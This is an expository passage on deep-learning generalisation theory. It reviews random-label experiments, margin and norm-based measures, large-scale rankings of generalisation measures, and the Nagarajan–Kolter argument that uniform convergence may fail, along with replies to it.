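In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained image classifiers on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, first with the true labels and then with random ones. A small version of the Inception network, with about 1.6 million parameters, fitted every training label both times. Its test accuracy was 86% after training on true labels and 10%, the same as guessing, after training on random ones. On ImageNet, a full-size Inception network fitted 95% of about 1.3 million random labels from 1,000 classes.

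Both CIFAR-10 runs used the same images, architecture and algorithm, so these alone cannot explain the difference in test accuracy. Since the network can fit random labels, the Rademacher complexity of the whole class is about 1, which gives a vacuous bound. Explicit regularisation, through weight decay (a penalty on the squared weights) and random cropping of the images, raised the test accuracy only from 86% to 89%.

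Margin bounds can in principle pass this test because they also depend on the trained weights. In the earlier example with orthogonal inputs, a linear classifier could also fit random labels, but only with a tiny margin.

In another experiment by Zhang and colleagues, a larger norm accompanied a lower test error. They fitted the MNIST digits exactly with a kernel method that found the smallest-norm solution. The norm was about 220 and the test error 1.2%. After they preprocessed the images with a wavelet transform, the norm rose to 390 but the test error fell to 0.6%. With R = 1, a functional margin of 1 and 60,000 examples, the main term of the basic margin bound would rise from 1.8 to 3.2 while the test error halved.

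### Normalised margins on true and random labels

Bartlett and colleagues made the same comparison in 2017 with a network similar to AlexNet, trained by plain stochastic gradient descent. The functional margins on CIFAR-10 looked similar for true and random labels. But the normalised margins, which they calculated by dividing by the norm-based complexity in their bound and by the size of the inputs, were clearly smaller for random labels. The normalised margins also stabilised during training, although the weights kept growing. They were larger on MNIST, which is an easier task, than on CIFAR-10.

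Some results fit the theory less well. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the normalised margins were about as small as on CIFAR-10 with random labels. Bartlett and colleagues consider this consistent with the large test error on CIFAR-100, but the similar margins don't reflect the fact that a network can learn something from true labels and nothing from random ones. Weight decay, which usually lowers the test error slightly, did not visibly change the margins.

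These experiments compare tasks of very different difficulty. It is harder to rank networks that have all learned the same task.

### Predicting the gap from hidden layers

In *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions*, Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues (2018) tried to predict the generalisation gap, which is training accuracy minus test accuracy. They used margins measured at the input and at three hidden layers.

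"Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions" estimates the distance from an example to a network's decision boundary from the gradient, because the exact distance is too hard to compute. If the correct class's score leads by 3 points and the lead can shrink by 6 points per unit of distance, the boundary is about half a unit away. The paper divides the distances at each layer by the spread of that layer's outputs and summarises them with five statistics. Four layers give 20 numbers per network, and a linear regression on their logarithms predicts the gap between training and test accuracy.

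The table shows how well the regression predicted the gap for networks left out of the fit. A value of 1 means a perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average gap.

| Margins used | 216 convolutional networks, CIFAR-10 | 216 residual networks, CIFAR-10 | 324 residual networks, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four layers, normalised | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Four layers, not normalised | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
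| Best single layer | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.94 |
| Output margins, normalised as in Bartlett and colleagues | 0.70 | not tested | not tested |

So margins contain a good deal of information about the gap, and the hidden layers add to it. But this isn't evidence for the theorem, because the regression's coefficients are fitted to the test results of other networks. A margin statistic's coefficient can take either sign, so the regression would predict well even if larger margins went with larger gaps. The networks also differed widely. Some of the convolutional ones were trained on data with 20% wrong labels, and others had so much weight decay that they couldn't fit the training set.

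Later methods ranked networks directly, without the regression. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) describes several that use only the mean or median of the hidden-layer margins.

### Ranking thousands of networks

*Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) reports the largest of these early comparisons. The researchers trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They varied width, depth, batch size, learning rate, dropout, weight decay and optimiser, and trained each network until its loss fell to the same threshold. They then tested 40 measures, including norms, margins and parameter counts.

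Each measure's score was Kendall's rank coefficient, which is the share of pairs of networks that the measure puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order. Four networks make six pairs, so a measure that gets five pairs right scores 5/6 − 1/6, or about 0.67.

A measure can score well even if it explains little about generalisation. A measure that identified a network's depth and was otherwise random would score 0.362, because depth affects the generalisation gap. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues therefore also compared networks that differed in only one setting, and averaged the scores over the seven settings. The depth measure scores only 0.11 by this method.

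Many of the norm-based measures correlated negatively with the gap, so networks with larger values tended to have smaller gaps. The correlation was very strongly negative for a bound similar to that of Bartlett and colleagues, based on the product of the layers' spectral norms. The best measures were based on sharpness, which is how much the loss rises when the weights change slightly.

This is compatible with the 0.70 in the table above, because a regression can make good use of a quantity whose correlation has the wrong sign, whereas a bound can't. The networks in the earlier study also had the same depth within each group, while the norm product can change a great deal with depth.

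Dziugaite and colleagues (*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, 2020) argued that averages hide important failures. They said a measure that explains generalisation should predict the effect of every kind of change to the training set-up, so they judged each measure by its worst results. They made 1.6 million ranking comparisons with 24 measures. Every measure had at least one experimental setting in which it always predicted the wrong direction of change.

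That is a strict test, because a measure fails it by doing badly in a single setting. On SVHN alone, some measures were fairly reliable in 90% of the settings. But a measure that usually works is of limited help to someone who wants to predict how a new training method will affect the test error.

### When a small change in training reverses the trend

More recent tests show that norms can easily change while the test error stays almost the same. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer residual network, on small images of clothing and changed one training setting at a time.

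They focused on the path norm, which is widely regarded as one of the best norm-based measures. To compute it, one multiplies the squared weights along each path from an input to an output, adds up the products and takes the square root. Unlike the product of the layer norms, it stays the same when we rescale a single hidden unit.

| Optimiser and learning rate | Path norm | As the training set grows |
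|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent with momentum, 0.01 | about 10⁵ at first | falls steadily |
| Adam, 0.01 | around 0.1 | no consistent direction |
| Adam, 0.001 | 10⁵ to 10⁶ at first | falls by a factor of about 10⁴ |

The test error curves were nearly the same in all three cases. Dividing the path norm by the margin did not remove the differences. In another experiment, with some labels randomised, a tenfold change in Adam's learning rate reversed the relation between the path norm and the share of wrong labels.

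The choice of optimiser may be responsible, since different optimisers favour solutions that are small in different norms. Zhang and Louis point to linear regression, where this can be worked out exactly. If training finds the solution with the smallest ℓp norm, that solution's ℓ1 norm keeps growing with the sample size when p is above 1.5 and levels off when p is below 1.5. They suggest, but have not proved, that something similar happens in deep networks.

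Norms are even less informative in networks with batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs to a standard size, so multiplying that layer's weights by 10 leaves the predictions and margins unchanged. Doing this to ten such layers multiplies the product of their norms by 10¹⁰. Zhang and Louis proved that two training schedules can produce identical predictions at every step while the weights grow to very different sizes.

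Measures based on sharpness or on noise in the weights are less sensitive to training settings, and Lemire Paquin and colleagues still listed flatness among the more promising predictors in 2026. But Zhang and Louis found that one of them, a leading PAC-Bayes measure, gave nearly identical values for MNIST, the clothing images and CIFAR-10, although the test errors were very different.

The measure that did best in their study depends on the probability that a network with random weights fits the training labels, and uses neither norms nor margins. It gave a non-vacuous bound, ranked the three datasets correctly and rose with label noise. But it depends little on how the network was trained, so it can't explain why one training method works better than another.

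### Whether a large margin is a cause

Even a perfect ranking would not prove that a large margin improves generalisation. Adding training data, for example, might widen the margin and separately lower the test error. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues reduced this problem by changing one training setting at a time, but that setting can still affect both the margin and the test error. They also used conditional independence tests to check whether a measure still predicts the gap between training and test error once the training settings are known.

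One could instead add a term to the training loss that rewards a large margin, but Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues warn that the result would be hard to interpret. The term can make optimisation more difficult, and ordinary training may already favour large margins, in which case the term would change little.

Farhang and colleagues controlled the normalised margin directly in *Investigating Generalization by Controlling Normalized Margin* (2022). In a standard training set-up, test performance followed the margin closely, but they could also produce networks in which the two had no apparent relation. A larger margin seems to help in some circumstances but, as in Breiman's boosting experiments, it does not reliably lower the test error by itself.

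If a proved bound were small enough for a particular network, the theorem would guarantee a low test error from the network's margin and norms. So whether margins explain generalisation depends partly on how small the bounds are.

### How large the bounds are

For deep networks, norm-based bounds are usually far above 1. Ledent and colleagues wrote in 2025 that such bounds are still "largely vacuous by large margins". Some newer bounds are smaller because they use the sizes of the hidden-layer outputs, measured on the training data, instead of worst-case products of norms.

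Most non-vacuous bounds for practical networks require compressing the network, adding noise to its weights, or using part of the data to choose the prior. Ledent and colleagues also mention a PAC-Bayes bound with Frobenius norms that is non-vacuous in some cases. It covers only two-layer networks with certain smooth activation functions, and it uses the average training error of networks with random weights.

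Norm-based bounds exist for transformers, the architecture behind large language models. But the non-vacuous bounds that Lotfi and colleagues obtained for language models in 2024 rely on compression, so they depend mainly on the model's compressed size.

Gastpar and colleagues showed in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023) that no bound can be uniformly tight in overparameterised settings. A bound can still be tight for particular algorithms and kinds of data.

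### Bounds that grow with the training set

A bound that is too large by a constant factor could still show how quickly more data reduces the error. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested this on MNIST with fully connected networks of depth 5 and 1,024 units per layer, trained on one example at a time. To make runs with different sample sizes comparable, they stopped each run when 99% of the training examples had a functional margin of at least 10.

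As the number of examples n grew, the test error fell in proportion to about n^(−0.43). The distance of the weights from their starting point grew at least as fast as n^0.4, and the product of the spectral norms grew in proportion to n. This growth outweighed the factor 1/√n in the bounds, so the bound of Bartlett and colleagues and a similar PAC-Bayes bound both grew at least as fast as n^0.68. With ten times as much data, the test error would fall by a factor of about 2.7 and the bounds would rise by a factor of about 4.8.

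The norm-based bounds grew with n, so in this respect they were worse than even a vacuous bound based on counting parameters, which shrinks as n grows. Choosing a larger γ didn't fix the problem. Measuring the weights from a better fixed centre wouldn't fix it either, because networks trained from the same starting point on two different samples also ended up further apart as n grew. The bounds behaved better with larger batches, so the growth is not universal.

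In *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan (2021) considered whether the networks have unusual margins only near their training examples, but did not find strong evidence for this. Nagarajan and Kolter instead blamed uniform convergence, and showed how it can fail by constructing a linear classifier.

### A linear classifier that generalises without uniform convergence

Every label in their example is correct, and each input has two parts. The first is a signal 2yu, where y is the label and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The second is Gaussian noise in D dimensions with total variance 32. Training starts at zero and takes one gradient step, which gives w = y₁x₁ + … + yₙxₙ.

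With n = 10,000 and D = 10 million, the signal adds 4 to the functional margin of every example. As in the earlier model of benign overfitting, the noise vectors are nearly orthogonal, so the noise part of w adds about 32 to the margin of a training example but close to zero to that of a new one. The last row of the table shows what happens when we reverse a training example's noise vector and keep its signal and label.

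| Example | From the signal | From the noise | Functional margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training example | 4 | 32 ± 1 | about 36 |
| New example | 4 | 0 ± 1 | about 4 |
| Training example with its noise reversed | 4 | −32 ± 1 | about −28 |

The training error is zero. On a new example, w fails only if the noise is at least about four standard deviations below zero, so the test error is about 0.004%. Yet w misclassifies every training example if the example's noise is reversed.

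The ordinary margin bound is vacuous here. The norm of w is about 6√n and R is about √32, so with a typical training margin the main term is about 1.9 for every n. A small margin is not the cause, since if the noise vectors were exactly orthogonal and equally long, all the training margins would be equal and w would be the maximum-margin classifier.

Nagarajan and Kolter proved that a two-sided bound doesn't improve when it covers only the classifiers that training can produce. A two-sided bound limits how far the training error can be from the test error in either direction.

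A bound that holds with probability 1 − δ may exclude some samples, as long as their total probability is at most δ. The class must contain the classifier that training produces from each remaining sample, and the bound must hold for every one of these classifiers on every remaining sample.

Reversing a Gaussian noise vector doesn't change its distribution. A sample S and its reversed version S′ are therefore equally likely, and the probability that both are allowed is at least 1 − 2δ, which is at least ½ when δ is at most ¼. For nearly all samples, the classifier w trained on S has a small test error ε and misclassifies all of S′. Some sample therefore meets all these conditions. On the allowed sample S′, this w has an error of 1, but its test error is at most ε. The two-sided bound must therefore be at least 1 − ε, even though every classifier in the class can have a test error below ε.

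Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a trained ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units. The inputs lay on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1, and each input was labelled by its sphere. The test error fell roughly like 1/√n as they increased the number of training examples, n, from about 4,000 to 65,000. But when they moved every training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network misclassified all the moved points.

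They conjecture that deep networks generally learn a simple boundary with many tiny irregularities near the training data. These irregularities rarely affect new examples but can make a two-sided uniform bound vacuous. The result does not cover training with an explicit penalty such as weight decay.

### Replace the classifier with a simpler one

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, replied that uniform convergence can still explain part of the result. They compare the trained classifier with a surrogate, a similar classifier that depends less on the details of the sample. If the trained classifier has zero training error, its test error is the sum of three terms:

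- the surrogate's training error
- the surrogate's test error minus its training error
- the trained classifier's test error minus the surrogate's.

Only the middle term needs uniform convergence. The surrogate may make some training mistakes in exchange for a smaller gap.

One of their examples resembles the linear classifier above, with strings of random bits as inputs. The trained classifier is correct on every string except those made by flipping every bit of a training string. It is almost never wrong on a new string, but it misclassifies the entire flipped copy of the training sample, so two-sided uniform convergence fails again. For the surrogate, they redraw the first k bits of each training string at random and average over the results. The surrogate then no longer contains enough information to identify exactly which strings the original gets wrong. With 100 bits and 10,000 examples,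 redrawing 30 bits is enough for their theorem to bound the expected test error of the original classifier at about 0.013%.

They also studied linear regression with noisy labels, a standard case of benign overfitting. There the surrogate is the smallest-norm fit to the same inputs with the noise removed from the labels.

They did not analyse Nagarajan and Kolter's linear classifier, but it has an obvious surrogate: w without its noise part. This surrogate has no training errors and few parameters, so its generalisation gap is easy to bound. Nagarajan and Kolter had already considered it, and they object that a bound for it does not fully explain why the original w generalises. To extend the bound to w, we must also show that the noise part rarely changes a prediction, which we can do here because we know the noise is Gaussian. For a real network, it's unclear how to find a suitable surrogate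 or bound the difference between the two.

### Bounds in one direction only

Nagarajan and Kolter also state that their theorem doesn't apply to one-sided bounds, which limit only how far the test error can exceed the training error. Such a bound is enough for a generalisation guarantee. The theorem's proof relies on the opposite gap, in which the error on S′ is much higher than the test error.

The symmetrisation step in the margin bound's proof introduces the Rademacher complexity, which doesn't distinguish between the two directions, even though the bound looks one-sided. In the linear example, suppose we take any sample and any random signs, and reverse the noise of the examples with sign +1. A classifier trained on the altered sample gets the original versions of those examples wrong and the others right. It therefore matches the signs as well as any classifier can, so the complexity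 is about ½ and the bound is about 1. Nagarajan and Kolter showed that PAC-Bayes bounds, although usually stated in one direction, have the same weakness in their examples.

A one-sided bound exists for the classifiers in the linear example, because all of them can have a test error below ε, but it is difficult to prove without first working out the test error. Koehler, Zhou and their colleagues managed this for some linear models with Gaussian inputs, using the norm bounds for interpolating classifiers described earlier. Ebtekar and colleagues wrote in 2026 that it remains unclear whether explanations based on uniform convergence apply to practical networks.
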